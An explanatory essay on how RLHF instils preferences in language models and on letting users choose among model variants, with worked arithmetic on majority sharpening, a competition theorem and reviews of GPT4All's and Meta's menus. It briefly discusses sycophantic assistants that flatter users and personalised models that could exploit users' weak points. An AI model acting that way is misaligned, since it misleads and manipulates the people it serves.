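# Letting users choose among language models with different preferences

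## How do preferences get into a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions at a certain length and in a certain tone, with warnings on some subjects and refusals on others. Researchers call these tendencies the model's preferences. The developer mostly sets them once for everybody, although users want different things. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raised the idea of letting users choose a model that matches their own preferences. The options they would have depend on how models acquire their preferences. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that score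 well under a model of human preferences.

### From paired answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer is blunt advice to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single run-through and a rest. It would be hard to write a rule that picks the better answer, but most people who read both will prefer one. RLHF turns many such preferences into a training signal.

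OpenAI set the standard method with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It started with GPT-3, a base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so nine answers gave 36 pairs.

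OpenAI used those pairs to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number that scores an answer to a prompt. In the last stage, the main model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People did not rate any answers in this stage. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers.

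The scores rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance of winning. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

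$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the answer the person chose scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

Simply maximising the score would be a mistake, because the reward model is only reliable for answers that resemble those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

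$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two distributions over answers have drifted apart, and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

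$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score divided by β. When β is small, dividing by it magnifies differences in score, so if people disagree, the model can favor the majority's answer much more strongly than the split in opinion warrants.

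### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a concise answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This gap encodes the split exactly. But the optimised policy multiplies the starting odds of a concise answer by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers concisely about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred a concise answer.

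The same formula gives the outcome for other penalties, and for a starting model that leans towards detail:

| Penalty coefficient β | Concise answers after training, even start | Concise answers after training, starting model 80% detailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

Only one of the six cells reproduces people's stated preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show more generally that in standard RLHF the policy matches the split when β is 1 and the starting model is indifferent between the answers. Starting models are seldom indifferent. When the team drew pairs of answers from two small open models, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, perhaps because the answers differed in length. With no penalty, even a 51–49 majority leaves the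 minority's preferred answer with zero probability. These results describe the policy that training moves toward. Developers often stop early, which reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues note that the target is still skewed.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training and discard the count. A 60–40 split then enters the data as if everyone had agreed.

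Sharpening is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the public believes, which nobody wants an assistant to repeat in half of its answers. But RLHF sharpens answers on matters of taste in the same way, which is a problem.

Xiao and colleagues built an optimiser that aims to reproduce the reward model's proportions, but this can leave the average user slightly worse off. Suppose 60% of users prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A model that answered concisely 60% of the time, at random, would give users the kind of answer they like 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that almost always answered concisely would reach about 60%. Matching the split does worse because the detailed answers go to users at random, whether or not they want them. Two models, one for each taste, could bring the figure close to 100%, provided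 that each user ends up with the right one.

A single reward model cannot adapt its scores to different users because each score depends only on the prompt and the answer. Pooled comparisons also hide differences between people. If 60% of raters always prefer concise answers and the rest never do, the tally is the same as if every rater preferred them 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula, as developers usually apply it, assumes something like the second case, in which everyone shares one taste and the variation is noise. Collecting more pooled comparisons would not distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone do not reveal the mix of types among raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and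 colleagues, 2024) instead keeps each rater's comparisons together, so that the pattern across them can show what that person likes.

When there are more than two possible answers, the highest-scoring one can be the first choice of few people. Suppose 40% of people want a paragraph, 40% want three pages, 20% want one page, and everyone prefers answers closer to their ideal length. The one-page answer then beats each rival by 60 to 40 and gets the highest score, although only a fifth of people like it best. Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem that explains this. With unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by their average win rate. This rule rewards broadly acceptable answers, and its critics say it favours bland ones.

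Disagreement also accumulates across traits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a 60–40 split between users who prefer direct answers and users who prefer answers with caveats. It adds that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style all at once. If three traits each split 60–40 and were independent (a simplification), the majority's choice on all three would suit about 22% of people.

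Early measurements suggest that real people disagree a good deal. Lambert and colleagues cite work from 2020 to 2022 in which reward models agreed with people on roughly 60–75% of comparisons. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their own labellers 72.4% of the time and of other labellers 69.6% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures are old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate reward models are now. A low figure also doesn't prove that a reward model is bad, because when people split 60–40 on a question, a model that ignores who is judging can match at most 60% of their answers. The InstructGPT labellers were also only a few dozen people, whom OpenAI had screened and instructed. PRISM studied a wider sample of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence that people's preferences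 about these systems are subjective and depend on context.

### Preferences that come in by other routes

RLHF is now one of several stages in post-training, which is everything that follows the initial training on text. Lambert also lists imitation of example answers, which comes before RLHF, and the more recent addition of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Many developers also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, using the method of Rafailov and colleagues. This method has the same optimum as RLHF, so the 60–40 arithmetic still applies.

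A language model has some preferences before raters judge any of its answers. The base model picks up leanings from its training text, and the penalty term keeps the trained model close to the base model. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so it can also bring in leanings from its training text. Lambert and colleagues say the field presumes, without examining it, that a model's only preferences are those in the collected comparisons. Raters also follow the developer's instructions about which styles or values to favour, so their choices partly reflect the developer's preferences.

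Developers also write preferences down. In one approach, a language model compares answers in place of human raters, following a written rubric or list of principles that developers sometimes call a constitution. This doesn't remove disagreement because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and somebody must still decide what to do when two principles conflict. The easiest method is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer or an app builder places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It takes effect at once and requires no training. Lambert gives the example of a prompt telling the model to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate.

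### Three things a menu can list

Here, a variant is any model or configuration that a user can pick, and a menu is the set of variants that a provider offers. Variants listed on the same menu may be implemented in quite different ways.

Each model offered to users may be trained separately. In the 60–40 case, a developer could train one model on the comparisons of people who prefer concision and another on those of people who prefer detail. Separately trained models can differ in any respect, and those from different developers also have different base models, so a user who picks one for its style also gets its knowledge and blind spots.

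It may be a set of reward weights on one model. Here the developer scores several qualities separately and combines them, for instance as

$$r = w_{\text{brief}}\, r_{\text{brief}} + w_{\text{thorough}}\, r_{\text{thorough}}, \qquad w_{\text{brief}} + w_{\text{thorough}} = 1.$$

A user who cares mostly about brevity might have a weight of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for another quality. These weights are the user's preference profile, which describes what the user wants from answers, and the model has to adapt its answers to whatever weights it receives. The weights can express fine differences in preference, but only for qualities that the developer thought to score.

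An option may also be a persona written in a prompt, such as the pirate or an instruction to be encouraging and brief. The prompt doesn't change the model's trained parameters, and the persona works only to the extent that the model follows the text. Adding a persona takes almost no effort, so long menus are easy to produce. Users can't tell from a label such as "Friendly" which of the three kinds of option they are choosing.

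### Style and values

People want different styles and different values from an assistant, and it is easy to confuse the two in a menu of models. Style is an answer's tone, length and formatting. Values are what the answer treats as right and important. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert and colleagues complain that the double use muddles the literature. Here it always has the moral sense.) Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses. Two answers that both advise reporting him, one in a blunt sentence and the other in a gentle page, differ in style. If one answer puts honesty first and the other puts loyalty first, they differ in values, even if they sound alike.

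Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and his examples support this. But an early use of RLHF was to make models refuse harmful requests, and deciding what counts as harmful is a value judgment. Many cases fall between style and values. For example, one reader may see a caveat on a medical answer as extra length, while another sees it as a sign of how much weight the answer gives to the risk.

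The training data do not separate the two. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a comparison does not record why the rater preferred an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether the choice reflected personal taste or a view of the public good. For example, the gentler answer to the panicking presenter is warmer, but it also tells the user to do less tonight. A rater who picks it may like the tone or agree with the advice, and a reward model trained on many such choices can learn to reward both.

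## Who proposed letting users choose, and why?

An early proposal came in OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published in February 2023. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and users were sharing answers they found politically biased or offensive. OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid. It said it was developing an upgrade that would let each user define the assistant's values "within broad bounds", and accepted that ChatGPT would then give some users answers that other people, including OpenAI, strongly disagreed with. It did not say which values users could set or what the controls would look like.

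OpenAI also warned that customisation without limits would help people who want to misuse the technology and would produce sycophantic assistants, which flatter users by repeating their beliefs back to them. It concluded that some limits would always apply and that it should not set them all by itself.

In October 2023, Lambert and colleagues argued that developers should tell users which preferences they intended a model to have, because the people who use a model may not share its raters' preferences. For instance, a model trained mostly on English comparisons may serve speakers of many languages. Lambert and colleagues called letting users choose a model that matches their own preferences "a potential improved solution" but noted "many technical challenges", which they did not spell out. The user would pick a whole model, as on the early hub GPT4All or among Meta's companion characters.

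Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined this idea in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call a model steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if its answers can faithfully reflect whichever of those attributes it is given. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a cultural group. Users would choose the attribute, and the developer would need only one model.

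The roadmap also defines two kinds of pluralism that require no choice from the user. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is a political term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable.) A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would give it. The earlier example of a user who asks whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses shows how they differ:

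| Kind of pluralism | What the user gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for reporting him, for talking to him first and for staying out of it | Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad list creates false balance |
| Steerable | Advice that follows from the outlook the user chose, such as putting loyalty first | Somebody must decide which outlooks to allow, and broad ones can turn into stereotypes |
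| Distributional | One answer, drawn at random in proportion to a population's views | Somebody must pick the population, and harmful views appear as often as people hold them |

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to give advice. As with matching a 60–40 split, users get the kind of answer they want only by luck.

In June 2026 Cristina Gârbacea of the University of Chicago argued more broadly, in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, that models should learn each user's preferences from conversations and feedback, and that users should be able to view, correct, override and delete what the model has learned. Users would edit a profile instead of picking from a menu. Tone and level of detail could vary, but factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. As evidence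 she cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. These gains support adapting models to users, but the benchmark doesn't test whether users choose well for themselves.

Gârbacea also answers six objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that today's models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that those people have nothing to compare the models with. That is true, but it also means nobody knows how much they would gain from having a choice. Another objection is that preferences shift with mood and wording, so a model that follows them may be responding to random variation. She answers that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a model should treat the changeable ones differently. That seems right, and the changeable preferences are also a reason to make switching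 between models easy.

A more serious objection is that if every user's model behaves differently, regulators and auditors no longer have one system to check. Gârbacea replies that personalisation can operate within fixed limits and that current models already behave inconsistently. This reply works well for a short menu of presets, since an auditor can test five of them, but less well for the millions of learned profiles she proposes.

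Critics also fear manipulation, because a model that has learned a person's values and weak points could exploit them. Gârbacea answers that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is manipulation too. This is her weakest reply, since a model that treats everyone alike hasn't learned any individual's weak points. An explicit menu largely avoids the problem, because a user who picks "concise" reveals very little.

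### What would choice achieve?

The main argument for letting users choose is that it avoids forcing one compromise on everybody. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. A unanimous preference must carry over to the collective ranking, the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking can always prevail.

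Suppose an assistant can respond to a question about fasting for three days with a plain answer, an answer with a warning, or a refusal. The public divides into equal thirds:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Warning | Plain answer | Refusal |
| One third | Plain answer | Refusal | Warning |
| One third | Refusal | Warning | Plain answer |

Two thirds of people prefer a warning to a plain answer, two thirds prefer a plain answer to a refusal, and two thirds prefer a refusal to a warning. Majority voting can't settle on one option, because each loses to another. If the answer affects only the person asking, there is no need to settle on one, because each person can have their first choice.

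But some answers, such as how to pick a lock, also affect the user's neighbours. If each user chooses freely, the most permissive user decides for the neighbours as well. People need a common answer in such cases, so they face the aggregation problem again. They also need to decide together which variants to offer, which one a new user gets, and what no variant may do. Even a variant trained on one group's comparisons still averages over that group's members.

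Arrow's theorem gives reason to expect that any method of combining preferences involves a value judgment, but it doesn't prove that RLHF fails. Gârbacea points out that the theorem concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to uncertain comparisons. Lambert and colleagues add that some theorists avoid the result by assuming that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

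OpenAI argued for user choice because its charter commits it to "avoid undue concentration of power". It said it would break that commitment if it set every limit alone or built a single, monolithic system. But a menu of models does little to spread power if one firm writes it, because that firm still chooses the options, the default and the limits, and can give every variant the same bias. For example, a drug company could sponsor a medical assistant with a chatty version and a terse version that both favour its drugs, leaving users in control of only the tone. A menu spreads power only if outsiders have a say in it or users can leave for a rival.

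Choice might also make a model's preferences visible. Lambert and colleagues observe that outside researchers can probe a closed chatbot for faults but can't probe the private reward model used to train it, which the developer may reuse to train the next model. A developer who offers several variants has to describe them somehow, and users can ask two of them the same question and compare the answers. However, a bias that all the variants share stays hidden. A developer could also publish a model's intended preferences without offering a choice, so this is an argument for disclosure rather than for choice itself.

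### Can biased providers correct one another?

The arguments about power and visibility are both stronger when the variants come from competing companies. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that even if every provider in such a market were biased, a user would, under certain conditions, do almost as well as with a provider that wanted exactly what she wants.

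They model the market as a game. A user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best action depends on facts she doesn't fully know. The providers' models have information about those facts. Each provider has a utility function, which scores every combination of action and facts from 0 to 1 by how much the provider likes it. The providers move first, and each commits to a model, meaning a fixed rule for how to reply at any point in a conversation. The user then learns how the models behave, uses them as well as she can, and chooses an action.

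A provider in this game cares what the user does even when she uses a rival's model, and it earns nothing for being picked. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, in which no provider can do better by changing its own model while the others keep theirs.

The result depends on a condition that they call market alignment. Write $u(a,y)$ for the user's utility when she takes action $a$ and the facts are $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ for provider $i$'s utility. There must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant $c$ such that

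$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

This means that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so the user's utility must lie in or near it. Every provider's utility can be far from the user's as long as the providers' biases roughly cancel.

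The theorem that best fits a menu of models covers a user who tries every model and then uses only the one that serves her best. In every Nash equilibrium, she gets a utility of at least $V^* - 2\varepsilon$, where $V^*$ is the utility she would get from a perfectly aligned provider.

The proof is short. Suppose she gets some lower amount $V$. Any provider could then switch to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and she would choose it. Because this is an equilibrium, no provider gains from the switch:

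$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{switch}}[U_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{equilibrium}}[U_i] \quad \text{for every } i.$$

We multiply each inequality by $w_i$ and add them up. On both sides, the weighted sum is within ε of the user's own utility, apart from the constant, which cancels. So $V^* - \varepsilon \le V + \varepsilon$, which means $V$ is at least $V^* - 2\varepsilon$.

### A case with two drug makers

Collina and colleagues motivate the condition with drug companies that sponsor medical models. Their example can be simplified to a doctor who must prescribe drug A or drug B, each equally likely to be the better one for her patient. Her utility is 0.7 if she prescribes the better drug and 0.3 if she prescribes the worse one. Firm A's utility is the same as hers, plus 0.3 if she prescribes A and minus 0.3 if she prescribes B. Firm B's utility is also the same as hers, but with the signs of these two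 adjustments reversed. Each firm would rather sell its own drug even when the other is better, but the average of their utilities is exactly the doctor's, so ε is zero.

| Model the doctor uses | Doctor | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's, which always recommends A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Firm B's, which recommends B whenever B is better and half the time when A is better | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
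| An honest one, from either firm | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With only Firm A in the market, the doctor would have only the first model and do no better than by tossing a coin. Firm B can attract her by offering the second model, which raises Firm B's utility from 0.20 to 0.75. Firm A can then win her back with a model slightly less biased than Firm B's. This continues until a firm offers an honest model, and the doctor then gets 0.70, as much as a perfectly aligned provider could give her.

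Now suppose both firms make drug A. Every weighted average of their utilities keeps the same bias, so ε is 0.3, and the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Both firms can go on recommending A every time, because a firm that switched to an honest model would win the doctor but lower its own utility from 0.80 to 0.70. Competition doesn't remove a bias that all providers share. If every AI company profits from longer conversations, for example, adding another company with the same business model won't help.

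A menu of differently biased models isn't enough if the firms that make them ignore what the others offer. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor's model and a defence lawyer's model. She gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each model's owner ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence makes half of the guilty look innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, even though she combines both models' information and the biases cancel exactly.

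### How far does the competition result reach?

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* has two further theorems about a user who consults all the models before acting. In the first, she again loses at most 2ε if a single aligned model could lead her to her best action. The second assumes that she reports her beliefs honestly in each round of conversation and picks better-looking actions more often, rather than always picking the best-looking one. A parameter λ measures how reliably she picks better-looking actions.

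This version sounds more realistic, but it adds two losses. One comes from her imperfect choices and is at most $\ln(\text{number of actions})/\lambda$, which is about 0.14 for four actions and a λ of 10. The other comes from errors in what she learns, and it shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With the same four actions and λ, the theorem guarantees a loss of 0.1 or less from these errors only after more than $10^{25}$ rounds. Real conversations may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of realistic length.

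Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a user better than any single model. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini played an ordinary person scoring 1,000 moral scenarios, then scored them again under 100 reworded versions of the prompt, which stood in for 100 imperfect providers. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to one. A plain average did worse than the best single version on the film ratings, so the improvement depended on the weights.

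They also used answers from a US opinion survey, with nine language models as the providers and individual respondents as the users. Weighted combinations again beat the best single model. In simulations of the game itself, with at most five or six providers, the user never got less than the theorem guarantees. Going from one provider to two usually helped her a good deal.

These results make the condition more plausible but don't show that it holds in a real market. The theorem requires a small gap in the outcomes that matter for the proof, while the experiments measured average squared error, which can be low even if a few gaps are large. The experiments also used 100 rewordings of a prompt for one model, rather than models from companies with different commercial interests.

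The team suggests that the condition could also arise by chance, if every provider aims at the user's utility and errs in its own random direction. By their formula, 415 providers would be enough for a 95% chance of success with ten actions, ten possible states of the world and an ε of 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent because they train on similar data with similar methods.

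Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that providers find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games, and that the user draws correct conclusions from whatever she reads. It also assumes that all users want the same thing.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop that last assumption in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They find that a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can offer each user a different model. The guarantee also requires that each provider's utility splits into a separate part for each user, and that the providers' parts for any one user combine to roughly that user's own utility. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely.

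An example with two providers and two users shows why. Provider 1 wants to inform user 1 but cares twice as much about keeping user 2 uninformed, and provider 2 has the opposite preferences. If each provider offers a single public model, informing one user means informing both, so neither provider shares anything useful. If they can tailor their models to each user, each provider informs the user it wants to inform, and both users learn what they need.

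A menu can sometimes replace this tailoring. Collina and colleagues describe a public model that uses its first message to ask what type of user it is talking to, then answers in the way that best suits that type. Users have no reason to lie, because the option meant for them is the best one for them. This protects every user only if losing one round of conversation makes little difference and the providers' utilities are close to weighted sums of the users' utilities, with no negative weights, so that no provider wants any user to do badly. In a test on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors in meeting this stricter condition on utilities were roughly 40% larger than for the condition used with tailored models.

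### The case for one collectively chosen default

OpenAI proposed in 2023 that users should be able to customise ChatGPT, and that the public should have a say in its default behaviour and in the limits that apply to everyone. OpenAI had already invited outsiders to look for faults in its models, had begun asking for public comments on AI in education, and was starting to pilot ways to gather opinions on how its systems should behave.

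One well-chosen default has advantages over a menu. People who never open the settings get the default, so it matters however long the menu is. A public process can settle questions like the lock-picking one, where the people affected are not the ones choosing. People who take part may also be able to change what the firm offers, rather than only choose from it. That depends on who takes part and on whether the firm has to accept the outcome.

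A common default also gives auditors one system to test and citizens some common ground. Gârbacea herself worries that shared facts could erode if everyone used a differently personalised assistant. But she cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, so sharing a model may narrow public debate.

A single default is still an aggregate of people's preferences, and there is little reason to make the minority accept the majority's choice on matters of taste. The case for a common default is stronger on moral questions, where the default need not take a side. The public could decide that the assistant should be Overton-pluralistic on these questions. The user with the dishonest colleague would then read the arguments for each course of action and decide for themselves.

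## What did the first model hubs and character suites offer?

Lambert and colleagues suggested that users could choose a model matching their preferences, and two products from 2023 gave them hope that this could work. One was GPT4All, a free program for running language models on an ordinary computer. The other was Meta's set of companion characters, chatbots with a name, a personality and often a face. Both let people with no technical training choose among variants. But neither helped much with choosing a model's values, because GPT4All's entries mostly covered technical details and Meta's covered hobbies and tone.

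### GPT4All's menu in October 2023

GPT4All started in March 2023 as a single model. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Nomic AI collected about a million answers from one of OpenAI's models, kept 437,605 of them, and used these to train Meta's LLaMA model. Larger organisations soon began releasing open models, which anyone can download, and Nomic turned from trying to train ever more capable models to distributing other people's. By August 2023 its program supported more than 35 models and had over 50,000 monthly users, according to data users agreed to share.

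Nomic compressed the models so they would fit on ordinary computers, storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This shrank a model with 13 billion parameters from about 26 GB to 7.4 GB.

On 5 October 2023 Nomic AI (2023) updated its menu for a new version of the program. The menu that Nomic AI published listed eight chat models:

| Model | Download size | Memory needed | Nomic's description of the answers | Commercial use |
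|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard v1.2 | 7.4 GB | 16 GB | Very long | No |
| Hermes | 7.4 GB | 16 GB | Long | No |
| Snoozy | 7.4 GB | 16 GB | Slower but better than those of another model, Groovy | No |
| GPT4All Falcon | 4.2 GB | 8 GB | Fast | Yes |
| MPT Chat | 3.9 GB | 8 GB | Fast | No |
| Mistral Instruct | 4.1 GB | 8 GB | None | Not stated |
| Mistral OpenOrca | 4.1 GB | 8 GB | None | Not stated |
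| Mini Orca (Small) | 1.9 GB | 4 GB | None | Yes |

Each entry also gave the number of parameters, and most named the developer or the kind of training data. The descriptions weren't a very reliable guide. Nomic called both GPT4All Falcon and MPT Chat the "best overall smaller model", compared Snoozy with a model that was no longer on the menu, and left the descriptions of both Mistral models blank.

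Many people would have had to choose a model based on practical limits rather than preferences. A small business owner with an 8 GB laptop could run five of the eight models, and the menu listed two of those as free for commercial use. The notes on length were the only details about the style of a model's answers. A user who wanted detail could pick Wizard, and one who wanted concise answers could avoid it, but Nomic didn't describe any model as brief.

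### Where values appeared on the menu

One word on the menu, "uncensored", did relate to values. Among developers of open models, it usually means that the training examples contain few refusals or moral warnings. Nomic's description of Hermes mentioned 300,000 uncensored instructions, and a later version of the menu also called Mistral Instruct uncensored. Anyone who picked Mistral Instruct in October, when its description was blank, was not told this.

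The word is also vague. A user can't tell from it whether a model will leave out medical caveats, write violent fiction or explain how to pick a lock, and may want only one of these.

Other preferences were built into the models but missing from their descriptions. MPT Chat came with a system prompt telling it to "refuse to do anything that could be considered harmful to the user". Nomic's description covered the model's speed, maker and licence but not this instruction.

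Nomic had also made a value judgment about which requests the first GPT4All model should answer. In preparing the training data, it treated refusals by OpenAI's model as faulty answers and removed them, along with malformed and very short answers.

Users who wanted more information could look at benchmark scores. Anand and colleagues compared the models on seven reasoning tests, and the average scores ran from 46.1 to 70.0. Wizard 7B scored 61.7 and Wizard 7B Uncensored scored 59.8. Their names suggest that they differ mainly in what they refuse, which the tests don't measure. A user who picked the higher score would have gotten the model that refuses more, whether or not they wanted it.

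### Cost, control and demand

Nomic's GPT4All showed that a variant can be cheap to make. The final version of the first model took about eight hours to train on eight data-centre chips and cost about $100. Nomic spent roughly another $1,300 on experiments and on answers from OpenAI. It kept the cost down by training only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the otherwise unchanged model.

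Training a model on another model's answers also saved money compared with paying people to compare answers. But a model trained this way tends to pick up the other model's preferences, so a company could produce many variants with similar values unless it deliberately chose different examples for each.

Running the models took up memory and disk space on users' own devices. Downloading all eight to compare them would have taken about 40 GB. Hosted hubs such as Hugging Face's HuggingChat and Quora's Poe ran the models on remote servers, so people could switch models without a large download. But somebody else pays for every answer, and the conversations leave the user's device.

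Running models locally also gave users unusual control over the menu of models. Outsiders could propose a model for Nomic's official list, and users could load a compatible model that wasn't on it. This partly answers the worry that a menu does little to spread power if one firm writes it. But a program that lets people load any model can't enforce the limits that OpenAI thought would always be necessary. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that unfiltered models can help people do harm, but consider it riskier to leave the technology to a few secretive groups.

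GPT4All's popularity is only weak evidence that people want to choose a model's preferences. Anand and colleagues report strong demand for models with a commercial licence and for compressed models that people could run on their own computers, but both concern access rather than preferences. Frustration with GPT-4's refusals also led some developers to build open alternatives, so a wish for different limits did play a part. The count of monthly users doesn't separate these motives or show how often people switched models. Many users may have wanted one free, private assistant and had no interest in the other models.

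Nomic AI now advertises more than 1,000 open models, but its descriptions are no better at helping users find one with the values they want. When Nomic added Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, its entry again covered speed, maker and licence. GPT4All's later documentation lists example models by size, memory, degree of compression, developer and licence. GPT4All does let users write their own system prompt, which may be a more practical way to get a preferred style than trying hundreds of models.

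### Meta's 28 characters

Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced 28 characters that people in the United States would be able to message on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, in addition to a general assistant called Meta AI. It introduced 14 of the characters by name, each with a celebrity's face and a one-line description. Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "no-BS, ride-or-die companion", and Tom Brady played Bru, a "wisecracking sports debater who pulls no punches".

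The characters differed in subject as well as tone. Eleven of the 14 descriptions gave the character a subject or activity, such as golf, cooking, anime or solving whodunnits. The other three, for Billie, Zach and Sally, described only a manner. Zach was a big brother who "will roast you — because he cares", and Sally was a free-spirited friend who tells people when to take a deep breath. The user panicking about tomorrow's presentation could have gone to Zach for bluntness or to Sally for reassurance. Meta's menu was closer to the proposal than GPT4All's in that a user could choose a manner without knowing anything about language models.

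The characters also differed in capability. Bru and Perry, a golfer, had access to more recent information, while the others mostly relied on information from before 2023. A user who picked Sally for her calm manner also got older information. The announcement disclosed this difference near the end, but not in the one-line character descriptions.

Meta promised characters with "more personality, opinions, and interests", but it didn't list their opinions, and the celebrity faces weren't a good guide to them. In *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady*, the *Fortune* reporter Sternlicht (2023) describes trying several characters in early October 2023, before they were available to the general public. Coco had the face of the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio, whom the chain Dunkin' sponsored. When Sternlicht asked for its favourite Dunkin' order, Coco answered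 that it didn't really go there because coffee made it jittery. Bru, which had Tom Brady's face, didn't seem to recognise Brady's brand of snacks. Meta's representative told Sternlicht that the celebrities were like actors playing a part and that the resemblance was mostly physical.

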